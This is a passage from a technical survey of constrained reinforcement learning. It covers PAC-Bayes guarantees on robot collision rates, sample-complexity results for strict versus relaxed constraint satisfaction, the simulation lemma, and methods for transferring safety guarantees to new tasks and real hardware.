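*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) avoids this problem by treating a whole trip as one example. The environment replaces the input, the policy's complete trajectory replaces the predicted label, and the trajectory's cost replaces the loss. The paper defines an environment as any factors external to the robot, such as an obstacle field, gusts of wind or an object to grasp. A delivery address also fits this scheme if the policy receives it as an observation.

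The translation needs several assumptions:

- Training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution, which nobody has to know.
- The designer can find the cost of any policy in every training environment, by simulation or by running the robot.
- Trips have a fixed maximum length and their cost is bounded.
- Any other randomness, such as sensor noise, comes from a source that does not depend on the choice of policy and that the designer can sample.

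The dynamics and sensors can be arbitrarily complicated. However, a trip of a thousand steps counts as a single example, so the n in these bounds is the number of goals or environments, however much data each yields. The VC dimension is also harder to calculate, because it now depends on which patterns of success and failure the policies can produce across environments, and those patterns depend on the dynamics as well as the neural network. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this calculation.

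### PAC-Bayes Control

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws the policy it will follow. The method of Majumdar and colleagues has four steps.

1. Before seeing any training environment, choose a distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior. It can encode a hunch about what works, and the bound is valid even if the hunch is wrong.
2. Collect N training environments and compute the policies' costs in them.
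3. Choose a second distribution P, called the posterior, that makes the right-hand side of the bound below as small as possible.
4. Report the resulting upper limit on expected cost in new environments.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of training environments,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( [D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) )

Here Ĉ(P) is the average training cost, and D(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the posterior equals the prior and grows as the posterior moves away from it. D replaces the ln M term used for the finite list. If the prior gives equal probability to 50 policies and the posterior puts everything on one of them, D is ln 50, or about 3.9. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is then about 0.08. For the final figure, the researchers use a sharper version of the inequality, which helps most when costs are close to zero.

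Their main test was a simulated ground vehicle that drove at a fixed 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measured distances along 20 rays, and the policy steered away from nearby obstacles. The 50 candidate policies differed in how strongly they reacted to obstacles at different angles. The cost was 1 if the vehicle hit something within 100 time steps and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost was again a violation rate. The team set δ to 0.01 and estimated the actual violation rates from 100,000 additional environments.

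| Training environments | Guaranteed upper limit on collision rate | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Training in more environments hardly improved the vehicle's performance. All of these policies satisfied the constraint with a budget of 0.10, but only the largest sample of environments provided enough data to prove it.

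A larger policy space loosens the bound. When Majumdar and colleagues let ten steering parameters vary continuously, 100 training environments gave a guaranteed limit of 22.4% on the collision rate, against a measured rate of 7.5%. Gradient methods can't directly optimize a collision measure that is either 0 or 1, so the team trained on the smallest distance to an obstacle and then computed the bound from actual collisions.

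They also flew a small drone, using 1,000 simulated environments to calculate an upper limit of 11.4% on its failure rate. The drone completed 18 of 20 real trials, which is consistent with the limit, but 20 flights are too few to check it closely. The proof also covers only environments like the simulated ones.

In a further experiment, the test distribution differed from the training distribution by a stated amount, with larger obstacles on average. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary bound guaranteed a collision rate of at most 7.0% on the training distribution. Measured rates on the test distribution were around 8%, so the ordinary bound would have been wrong there. A bound that included an allowance for the shift was 19.7%. More training data would reduce the statistical part of that bound but not the allowance for the shift.

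These experiments minimize a single cost, with no separate reward. But the inequality holds for every posterior at once, so an operator could choose the one with the highest reward among those with a guaranteed collision rate of at most 0.10. With probability 1 − δ, that posterior would be strictly feasible on average over goals, at some loss of reward. The same bound can cover a policy whose actions pass through a shield, because the shield is then part of how the trip unfolds.

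### Learning the constraint from several tasks

So far the operator has been able to measure the cost, but some constraints are never written down, and an agent has to infer them from the behavior of people who respect them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

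The method assumes that the reward for each task is known and that the tasks share the same dynamics and the same hidden constraint. If an expert passes up behaviour that would have earned more reward, the constraint probably forbids it. The algorithm first trains a policy for each task to maximize reward under the current guess at the constraint. It then changes the guess to penalize whatever these policies do that the experts did not, and repeats both steps.

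This procedure works poorly with demonstrations from only one task. An expert doing one task visits a small part of the world, while a learner with some randomness in its behaviour will try nearly everything within reach. The guessed constraint that best separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's forbids every place the expert did not go, including safe ones. A robot that learned only from deliveries to the north of town might treat the south as off limits. With demonstrations from many tasks, the experts' routes cover more of the safe places.

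The sample formula resembles the one for a finite list of policies, with candidate constraints in place of policies. For a set F of candidates and tasks of T steps, Kim and colleagues need a number of tasks K of order

K ≥ O( ln(|F|/δ) · (2T)² / ε² )

With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the constraints found during training then limits both violations and lost reward on new tasks from the same distribution. On these tasks, policies trained under that constraint exceed the experts' violation of the true constraint by at most (3ε + ε̄)T on average, and fall short of the experts' reward by at most 2εT. The term ε̄ measures how far the sequence of guesses was from the best single guess in hindsight, and it shrinks as training continues. The theorem also assumes that the experts respect the true constraint on average and that every candidate constraint leaves at least one policy feasible.

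Going from a thousand candidate constraints to a million increases the logarithm by about 70% at δ = 0.05. Identifying the true constraint exactly is far more demanding. Kim and colleagues' condition for exact identification requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which means 400 for a world with 100 states and four actions. The statistical guarantee avoids this requirement because it allows mistakes in places that new tasks rarely give the agent a reason to visit.

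In the maze experiment, a simulated four-legged robot could walk through walls but was penalized for each step inside one. The ten tasks had different combinations of start and goal. A network trained on one task learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed to recover the maze. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered it. The experiment supports the argument about coverage, but it does not test the guarantee for new tasks, because all ten tasks supplied demonstrations.

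### Rare violations

The bounds so far allow for a policy chosen with the help of the same data. If the operator sets aside some goals, finishes training and only then runs the policy on them, the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose the robot makes one trip to each of n held-out goals, drawn independently, and never violates the constraint. If its true violation rate were p, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record a 5% chance satisfies

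(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which means p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If an agent violates no constraints on n sampled goals, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. This bound is 10% for 30 goals, 1% for 300, and 0.01% for 30,000. At a rate of 0.01%, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would average one violation a day.

This requires far fewer trips than the general bound. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million to estimate a single policy's violation rate to within 0.01 percentage points, because it does not account for how little a rate near zero varies from sample to sample. But the 3/n bound holds only if the goals were not used to choose the policy. An operator who tries 1,000 policies on the same held-out goals and keeps one that had no violations needs about 990 goals to certify a violation rate below 1%, because an unsafe policy may have avoided violations by chance.

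The figure 3/n also bounds only an average over trips, so a few addresses could still have a collision on every trip.

Average reward is easier to estimate than the violation rate because every trip contributes information about it. Suppose rewards average 6 and typically vary by about 2 from trip to trip. Then 300 trips give the average to within about 0.23, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But if none of those 300 trips has a violation, we still cannot tell whether the violation rate is one in 200 or one in a million. That hardly matters if the violation is a scratched bumper, but the acceptable rate of fatal collisions may be far below one in 200, and halving that rate doubles the number of violation-free trips required.

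The same scarcity affects training. If a violation occurs on one trip in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that 300 training trips include none. A Lagrange multiplier then has no violations to respond to, and the training data do not distinguish the policy from a perfectly safe one.

The same problem affects rewards. If each trip earned 6 but one in 10,000 ended in an accident worth −50,000, the true average reward would be about 1, yet 97% of samples of 300 trips would give an estimate near 6. An average over a modest sample is unreliable whenever a rare event dominates the true average, whether designers call the event a cost or a negative reward. A constraint on minor scrapes with a budget of 0.10 is no harder to verify than average reward, but a constraint on deaths or serious breaches is much harder.

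## Why exact constraint satisfaction takes more data than high reward

In the finite-list argument, an operator who wanted strict feasibility had to accept only policies that were safely under budget in training, which could exclude the best ones. Vaswani and colleagues worked out how much extra data strict feasibility takes when an agent learns a single task. Before their work, the best known sample bounds were higher for constrained problems than for ordinary MDPs, but nobody knew whether constrained problems needed more data or the proofs were loose.

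### The two sample counts

The learner knows the rewards and costs but not the transition function. It can query a simulator (a "generative model" in this literature), which takes any state and action and returns a random next state. The sample complexity is the number of queries it needs. The formulas use these symbols:

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
- γ is the discount factor. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so J(π) and C(π) lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.
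- ε is the tolerance that the definitions of relaxed and strict feasibility called τ.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.
- ζ is the safety margin, the budget d minus the lowest expected cost of any policy.

Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the learner needs

- relaxed feasibility: SA ln(1/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples
- strict feasibility: SA ln(1/δ) / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples

The relaxed sample count is also the best possible for an ordinary MDP, so adding a constraint with a small tolerance requires essentially no extra data. The strict count is larger by a factor of 1/(ζ²(1−γ)²), and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

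The extra factor is the square of the ratio of the highest possible cost, 1/(1−γ), to the margin. It equals 1 only if the margin is as large as the highest possible cost, in which case the constraint rules nothing out.

The learner uses the same method in both cases. It samples the same number of next states for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies, and solves the resulting constrained MDP with a Lagrange multiplier λ. At each iteration, it finds the policy that maximizes reward minus λ times cost, which is an ordinary MDP problem, then raises λ if that policy is over budget and lowers λ if it is under. It outputs an equal mixture of all the policies it found.

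These policies depend on the data, so the estimates must be accurate for every policy the method might produce. The method therefore rounds λ to a finite grid and adds tiny random amounts to the rewards to break ties between actions. The amount of data needed then depends on the size of the grid only through a logarithm, as it did through ln M for the finite list.

### Where the extra factor comes from

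Under relaxed feasibility, the learner plans with a slightly loosened budget. The best feasible policy then remains eligible even if the learner slightly overestimates its cost, and the chosen policy exceeds the true budget by no more than the tolerance. The learner must estimate both cost and reward to within about ε.

Strict feasibility requires the opposite adjustment, and the extra factor follows in five steps.

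1. Suppose the estimated cost of a policy may be too low by as much as Δ. To be sure that C(π) ≤ d, the learner has to plan with a budget of d − Δ.
2. The tighter budget reduces the best achievable reward by at most λ\*Δ, where λ\* is the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem, or the price in reward of one unit of budget.
3. That price is at most about 1/(ζ(1−γ)), so the loss is at most about Δ/(ζ(1−γ)).
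4. To keep the loss below ε, the learner needs Δ to be no larger than about εζ(1−γ), and has to estimate cost that accurately.
5. Estimating values to accuracy Δ takes about SA/((1−γ)³Δ²) samples. Substituting εζ(1−γ) for Δ gives SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

Mixing policies explains the limit on the price in step 3. The agent can follow the best feasible policy most of the time and the safest policy, whose cost is d − ζ, with probability Δ/ζ. The mixture costs at most d − Δ. It gives up at most a share Δ/ζ of the reward, and no policy can earn more than 1/(1−γ). (The published proof allows for twice the loss in step 2, because the best policy's cost may also look higher than it is.)

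For the delivery robot with a budget of 0.10 and a margin of 0.05, tightening the budget by 0.01 means parking on 0.01/0.05 = one fifth of trips, which gives the drop in reward from 6 to 4.8 found earlier. At a budget of 0.2, the same argument gives an upper bound of 0.47 on the loss, but the robot loses only 0.1 because it can replace some alley trips with boulevard trips instead of parking. A task is therefore easier than the formula implies when the agent can reduce cost while giving up little reward.

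With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, or 1% of the highest possible reward, the numbers are as follows.

| Safety margin, out of a possible 100 | Accuracy needed for cost | Samples, compared with relaxed feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 times |

Relaxed feasibility takes about a million samples per state-action pair here, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A margin of 10 raises this to 100 million, and a margin of 1 raises it to 10 billion.

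The learner does not need to know the margin ζ beforehand. It can estimate ζ to within 20% using about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) more samples, which is never more than the strict count.

### Why no algorithm avoids it

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the lower bound with a choice between two options. Expressed in terms of costs, the first option has a reward of 1/(1−γ) and a cost of d + ζ, and the second has no reward and a cost of d − ζ. The best policy that keeps expected cost within the limit d picks each option half the time. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 1, its expected reward is 50.

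Suppose the learner overestimates the cost of the second option by 0.1 and has everything else right. To stay within the budget according to its estimate, it picks that option with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and earns 47.4, which is 2.6 less than it would earn with the correct cost. If it underestimates the cost by 0.1, it picks the option too rarely and exceeds the budget by about 0.05.

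The full proof has to hold for every possible algorithm, so it embeds a similar choice in a larger task. The agent first moves through a branching tree to one of many sites. At each site it can rest, which earns no reward but keeps cost low, or work, which earns a reward of 1 per step until it drops out. The actions available while working differ only in the chance of dropping out.

In the base version of the task, one reference action is very slightly better than all the others. In each of SA alternative versions, one other action is slightly better than the reference action. A better action also has a lower total cost, so the agent can work more and rest less within the same budget.

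The direct difference in reward between these actions is only about εζ(1−γ), and a learner that only maximized reward could ignore it. The constraint multiplies this difference by about 1/(ζ(1−γ)), raising it to about ε. To be both strictly feasible and near-optimal, the learner must therefore sample each of the SA actions enough to detect a difference of εζ(1−γ). This takes about ln(1/δ)/((1−γ)³(εζ(1−γ))²) samples per action, and the strict count is the total over all SA actions. The theorem applies when γ is close to 1 and ε and δ are small.

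The lower bound applies to learners that must achieve both exact feasibility and near-optimal reward. Feasibility alone can take far fewer samples. If all cost estimates are accurate to within ζ/2, the policy with the lowest estimated cost, such as parking for the delivery robot, is certain to be within the budget. Estimates this accurate take only about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples.

The difficulty also arises when the constraint is on a reward rather than a cost. The original theorem concerns a second reward that must reach a minimum, so it would apply equally to an operator who required a guaranteed delivery income and then minimized collisions.

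For the hardest tasks with a given margin, the strict count also grows without bound as the margin approaches zero. But if an authorization rule forbids an action that the designer can name in advance, such as opening a particular file, the designer can remove the action and no data are needed. The agent may still need a lot of data if it has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to a breach.

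### Online learning, average reward and several constraints

Later papers derive the two counts in other settings. In the table, H is the number of steps in an episode, k is the number of constraints, and W measures how long the effects of the starting state can last.

| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, one constraint | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
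| Online learning | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) episodes |
| Long-run average reward | SAW/ε² | SAW/(ζ²ε²) |
| Simulator, k constraints | kSA/((1−γ)³ε²) | k³SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |

An online learner has no simulator and sees only the states that its own actions lead to. The separation persists in this setting, with an extra factor of H²/ζ², according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. The lower bound for simulators also applies online, because any online method can be run inside a simulator and so cannot beat that bound.

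In this setting, the total overshoot from imperfect estimates grows roughly like √(SAH³K) over K episodes. Planning with a budget tightened by Δ adds Δ of slack per episode, or KΔ in total, which offsets the overshoot once K reaches about SAH³/Δ². Setting Δ to about εζ/H gives the strict count, SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²).

Later episodes that stay under the constraint limit thus offset earlier ones that exceed it, which is possible because the guarantee covers only the mixture of all the policies used. Early violations are likely because the algorithm deliberately underestimates how much seldom-tried actions count toward the limit, so that it will explore them.

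For tasks without a natural end, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces the discounted sum with the long-run average per step. Its W is the sum of two bounds, one on how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost in the long run, and one on how long the system takes to settle into the states it keeps revisiting. Average costs lie between 0 and 1, so the extra factor is 1/ζ², and a margin ζ of 0.1 again means 100 times as many samples.

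The separation also holds here, with two qualifications. The upper bounds assume a condition on how much values vary from step to step. The settling-time part of the lower bound applies only to methods that sample every state-action pair equally often, while the other part applies to any method.

Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) treat several constraints at once in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. They define the margin ζ as the largest distance by which a single policy can satisfy all the constraints, so adding a constraint cannot increase it. They prove upper bounds but no lower bounds. The dependence on ζ must still be real, because repeating a single constraint k times gives a problem with k constraints, so any lower bound for one constraint also applies to k.

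The increase from k to k³ may not be necessary. Buckley and colleagues attribute it to their proof, in which the number of combinations of multipliers grows exponentially with k. They cite an earlier strict bound that grows only in proportion to k, though it depends more heavily on the discount factor.

The results in all four rows assume that the learner can list every state. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the relaxed and strict problems in linear constrained MDPs, which can have too many states to list, and again measures difficulty by the margin.

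### Why other results find no difference

Other work concludes that constraints add almost nothing to the data needed for learning. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) builds a constrained learner from reward-free exploration, in which an agent first explores without any reward and can then compute a good policy for any reward function it receives.

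Their algorithm assigns a weight to each constrained quantity, computes the best policy for the weighted sum, and runs it for one episode to estimate its returns. It then shifts weight towards any quantities that violate their constraints and repeats. These repetitions add a negligible number of episodes to those used for exploration. The total for k constraints is about min(k, S)·H⁴SA/ε² episodes and does not depend on the margin.

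The explanation is how success is defined. Miryoosefi and Jin accept a policy whose returns are within ε of the allowed set, a standard called relaxed feasibility. PACC learning has a similar tolerance, and Vaswani and colleagues also find that no extra data is needed when they allow one.

The same formula gives the sample counts for relaxed and strict feasibility. A learner that achieves relaxed feasibility with tolerance Δ, on a budget tightened by Δ, is strictly feasible on the original budget. Its reward stays within about ε of the best if Δ is about εζ(1−γ). Substituting this Δ into the relaxed count gives the strict count. Exact satisfaction takes more data because Δ must be much smaller than ε, the tolerance the operator accepts for reward.

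### What this means for held-out goals

All of these theorems concern learning one task, and every sample comes from the task used to evaluate the policy. A zero-shot policy has no samples from its new task, so we cannot use the sample counts to estimate how likely it is to stay within the budget there. The counts also do not imply that a goal-conditioned policy's constraint gap will be larger than its reward gap.

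Making the goal part of the state turns the whole town into a single constrained MDP in which each trip begins with a random address. The theorems then apply, but they guarantee that the agent stays within budget only on average over addresses. With forty thousand addresses, there are forty thousand times as many states, so the sample count is also forty thousand times larger. The learner also has to sample from every state, which includes every address, so no goal is held out.

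The agent needs much less data if a new address changes only the reward, because data gathered for one address then help with all the others. Miryoosefi and Jin describe reward-free methods whose sample count grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward functions, if the list is fixed in advance. For forty thousand known addresses, that logarithm is about 11. Other methods cover any reward function, but their sample count grows with S² instead of S.

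Together with the tightening argument, this suggests that one long enough exploration phase could allow strict feasibility for every address, including those the robot never practised. However, the learner would have to use its estimated model to plan separately for each address. A goal-conditioned policy instead produces actions directly from the goal, and none of these theorems bounds the resulting error.

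If a new goal also changes the dynamics, old data may be of little use. In the worst case, a learner that starts from scratch on such a task needs the full amount of data that strict constraint satisfaction requires. That amount depends on the new task's margin, which is how far below the budget the safest policy stays. An address with a tenth of another's margin can take 100 times as much data, even if both are equally easy to reach.

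## How far a constraint guarantee reaches when the task changes

A policy that stays within its constraint budget on one task should use about as much of that budget on a very similar task. We can calculate how similar the tasks must be using only a limit on how much the new task differs from one the agent trained on, without assuming anything about where the new task comes from.

### The distance between two tasks

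For tasks with the same states and actions, Ni and Kamgarpour use a distance that Feng, Yin and Yang defined in 2019. It is the largest of four numbers:

- the difference in reward, at the state and action where it is greatest;
- the difference in cost, at the state and action where it is greatest;
- the total variation distance between the two starting distributions;
- the total variation distance between the two distributions of the next state, again at the worst state and action.

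Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.02, one can draw from both together so that the outcomes differ only 2% of the time. Suppose ice at one corner makes the robot skid into the next lane on 2% of its turns there, and nothing else changes. The distance between the dry town and the icy one is then 0.02, even if the robot rarely visits that corner.

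### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is a standard result about how much a policy's value can change when the model of the task is slightly wrong. If two tasks are ε apart, the expected cost of any fixed policy differs between them by at most εL, where

L = 1/(1−γ) + 2γ/(1−γ)²

To see why, suppose the policy runs in both tasks side by side from the same starting state, and each step has a cost between −1 and 1, as Ni and Kamgarpour allow.

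1. While the two runs are in the same state, their costs differ by at most ε per step. The discounted total is at most ε/(1−γ).
2. At each step, the chance that the runs move to different states is at most ε.
3. Once they have separated, their remaining costs can differ by at most 2/(1−γ), the gap between paying 1 forever and paying −1 forever.
4. The separation can happen at any step, and the discount weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to γ/(1−γ). Separations therefore contribute at most ε × γ/(1−γ) × 2/(1−γ) = 2γε/(1−γ)².

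Adding the results of steps 1 and 4 gives εL. A difference in starting distributions could add as much as 2ε/(1−γ), which L does not include. If costs lie between 0 and 1, however, the gap in step 3 is half as large, and εL also covers the difference in starting distributions whenever γ is at least one half.

The table shows the largest shift ε for which the lemma still guarantees that a policy stays within budget, given how much of the budget the policy left unused in training.

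| γ | Highest possible cost | L | Largest ε if 1 unit is unused | Largest ε if 10% of the highest cost is unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,900 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

At γ = 0.99, the lemma guarantees that a policy 10 units below its cost limit stays feasible only if the new dynamics send it to a different state on at most about one step in 2,000. At one step in 200, εL is about 100, the maximum possible cost, so the lemma no longer rules out any cost.

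*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) describes the original bound as quite loose, and vacuous at the large discount factors common in practice, and derives the tightest possible version. One source of slack is that step 4 keeps counting new separations after the runs have already separated. This matters for large shifts but hardly at all for small ones. Suppose a policy has no cost in training, and the new task adds a one-in-10,000 chance per step of falling into a ditch, where the robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. At γ = 0.99, its expected cost rises from 0 to 0.98. The lemma's limit is 1.99, about twice the actual increase.

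In most tasks, mistakes do less damage than in this example. If the robot could climb out of the ditch after ten steps, the same shift would raise its expected cost by only about 0.09. The lemma does not account for recovery because it assumes that any mistake may be permanent.

### Reward obeys the same bound

The derivation applies to rewards as well as costs, so a fixed policy's reward also changes by at most εL. The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect a larger constraint gap than reward gap. But a constraint is either satisfied or violated, so the policy needs enough unused budget to absorb the change. Ni and Kamgarpour show that a policy that is ξ under budget on the training tasks is still at least ξ − εL under budget on a task at distance ε.

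The constraint also makes it harder to stay close to the best achievable reward. Without one, the best policy for the old task falls short of the best for the new task by at most 2εL. With one, Ni and Kamgarpour's limit is

2εL × (1 + 2/(ξ(1−γ)))

which is 21 times as large at γ = 0.9 and a safety margin of 1. A shift in cost acts like a change in the budget, and a unit of budget can be worth up to about 1/(ξ(1−γ)) in reward, as in the sample-count argument. Even then, the old policy may be over budget on the new task.

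A designer can extend the guarantee by training on many tasks, so that every new one is close to some training task, and finding one policy that has margin to spare on all of them. Suppose only road friction varies, on a scale from 0 to 1 chosen so that a difference in friction equals the distance between tasks. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, the nearest training task must be within 1/190, and 95 evenly spaced tasks are enough. If three such factors vary independently, the grid needs 95³ tasks, or about 857,000. (Ni and Kamgarpour use a policy of this kind as a safe fallback while the agent adapts to its new task.)

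### New goals and new dynamics

Two addresses can be far apart by this measure just because their rewards are in different places. The reward term can be dropped from the distance when only the constraint matters. If a new address changes only the reward, the remaining distance is zero.

Even when the distance between two tasks is zero, a goal-conditioned policy can break its constraint on the new task, because its behaviour changes with the address. The side-by-side argument still gives a bound. If the policy's action for the new address differs from its action for an old one with probability at most κ in every state, and costs lie between 0 and 1, its expected cost changes by at most κ/(1−γ)². But at a junction where the policy turns left for one address and right for the other, κ is 1 and the bound is useless. Closeness between tasks is therefore little evidence of safety for a truly new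 goal. That evidence has to come from a sample of goals, or from a part of the system whose safety does not depend on the goal, such as a shield.

When the road is icy but the address is familiar, the policy's choices stay the same, so the simulation lemma does apply. However, it covers only very small changes. The methods below cover larger ones by assuming more about what can change or by training for worse conditions than the simulator predicts.

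### Transfer when the safety-relevant dynamics are preserved

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a policy called the guide in a laboratory or simulator where violations do no harm. The guide receives the cost signal but no task reward, and a bonus for moving a long way at each step makes it explore. The agent learns its real task later, and from then on it has to be safe.

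The guarantee for the guide assumes that the two environments share the same actions, that the real budget is at least as large as the training budget, and that a mapping translates each real state into a training state without losing anything relevant to safety. The last assumption means that if two real states translate to the same training state, any given policy and action must have the same expected future cost in both. For the delivery robot, the mapping could delete the address from the state, provided the address does not affect collisions.

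Under these assumptions, a policy has the same expected cost in both environments, so any policy that is safe in training is also safe in the real environment. The proof is short because the assumptions already require the two tasks to be identical in everything that affects cost, though they may differ greatly in other ways.

However, the guide cannot deliver parcels because it has no access to the address. Yang and colleagues train a second policy, the student, on the real task, but the theorem does not cover the student. They reward the student for choosing actions the guide would probably choose, and they increase the weight on this reward when the student is unsafe. In the more successful of two schemes for sharing control, the student acts until its first unsafe step, and the guide then takes over for the rest of the episode. This scheme suits a limit on the episode's total cost, but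 not a ban on all unsafe steps.

The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with goals and hazards, and covered three layouts of increasing difficulty with ten random seeds each. With this control scheme, the agent stayed within the budget throughout training on all three. The only other method that did so relied on an expert already trained on the target task. Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method both exceeded the budget early on, and in the hardest layout, where the goal and all obstacles moved between episodes, neither ever became safe. Pre-training them on the cost signal did not fix this, so a safe starting policy evidently does not stay safe by itself once a new reward begins to change it.

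### Robust transfer when the dynamics change

The assumption of identical safety dynamics rarely holds exactly outside a simulator. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) drop it in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They make the agent robust in the controlled environment, then prove that it transfers safely to environments with different dynamics, under an assumption they describe as mild. In their experiments, the resulting policies remained safe after the dynamics changed.

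Zubia and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, pursue the same aim by disturbing the guide's actions during training. The goal is for the guide to stay safe under the worst-case dynamics of the new environment, even when its commands are not carried out as intended. Disturbed actions represent some changes well. For example, a robot that turns too little on ice behaves as if its steering command had been weakened. They represent other changes poorly, such as a new wall across the road, which no disturbance to the steering resembles.

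### Simulation to reality

Total variation distance is a poor measure for robots whose movements are predictable. If a wheel slips slightly and the robot always ends up a millimetre to the left of where the simulator puts it, the two distributions do not overlap, and the distance is 1, its maximum. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, in this case one millimetre.

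Their version of the bound is

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γℓ/(1−γ)) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states the policy visits in simulation. The constant ℓ limits how quickly expected future cost can change as the state changes. Simulator errors on a street the policy never uses do not weaken this guarantee, but they can increase the simulation lemma's task distance, which is set by the worst state anywhere.

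Domain randomization, the usual way to prepare for an imperfect simulator, trains the policy across many simulators with randomly varied properties such as friction and mass. As and colleagues construct an example in which this fails even though every simulator is within ε of reality. The agent makes one choice, then lands either in a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 forever or in one that gives neither. In every simulator, the riskier action leads to the first state with probability ½ + ε, and the cost budget is set to just allow this. In reality the probability is ½ + 2ε. Averaging over simulators does not help because they all underestimate this probability. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the budget is 4.59 and the real cost is 4.68, so the policy is no longer strictly feasible, though it would pass with a tolerance of 0.1.

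SPiDR penalizes disagreement between simulators. At each step, it predicts the next state with several simulators and adds λ times the variance of their predictions to the cost. As and colleagues prove that if this penalty is everywhere at least as large as the worst mismatch term in the bound, any policy that keeps the penalized cost within budget also keeps the real cost within budget. The guarantee requires that at least one policy meets the budget on the penalized cost and that expected future cost changes gradually with the state.

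The weak point is inferring the mismatch with reality from disagreement among simulators. Nobody can measure the mismatch without real data, and simulators that share a mistaken assumption may agree perfectly. As and colleagues justify using the variance by assuming that reality is close to the average simulator and that the predictions always have some minimum spread. Their bound still contains a term for mismatch that the variance does not capture. They also choose λ partly by experiment, starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the cost approaches the budget, so only the first deployment is strictly zero-shot.

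The hardware results are still encouraging. Policies were trained in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, whose cost counted time steps with a joint near the end of its range. With domain randomization alone, both robots stayed within the cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. With SPiDR, both stayed within it in reality, though over only five trials for the car and ten for the Go1. Despite the penalty, the Go1 completed every trial without falling, and the car earned more reward than the one trained with domain randomization alone, which tended to overshoot the target.

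Training to a tighter budget would be simpler, but when As and colleagues tried this on the race car, the car still exceeded the real limit, even with a training budget of zero. The algorithm had failed to find a policy that met the zero budget in simulation. A uniform reduction also treats every state alike, while SPiDR applies the largest penalties where the predictions are least reliable. In a simulated version of the race-car task, widening domain randomization's range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 still left the policy over budget on the test car.

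### Systems with an inner and an outer part

Some machines have a structure that stops errors from building up. A quadrotor's tilt, for example, affects how it moves, but its position does not affect how it tilts. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) use this structure in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*. They train a policy on a simplified model in which the quadrotor reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the full model, a conventional controller follows the commanded tilt and always lags slightly.

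They define safety as staying inside a safe region for a whole flight. If the policy does so with probability at least 1 − δ on the simplified model, then on the full model the probability is at least

1 − δ − q(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here e₀ is the initial gap between actual and commanded tilt, and α is the share of the gap that remains after each step. D is an upper bound on the total expected change in the command over the flight, β is how much of each change turns into a new gap, and q is how strongly a gap alters the distribution of the next position and velocity. If δ = 0.025, e₀ = 0, β = D = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 0.925 when α = 0.5, but falls to 0.725 for a sluggish controller with α = 0.9.

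The proof adds up one-step differences, much like the proof of the simulation lemma. The lemma allows the dynamics to differ by the full ε at every step, but here the difference fades as the controller catches up, so the loss grows with the length of the flight only if D does. The formula assumes that D is limited, which ordinary training does not ensure. A policy that keeps jerking the command back and forth increases D until the formula no longer guarantees anything. Rabiei and colleagues leave enforcing a limit on D to future work.

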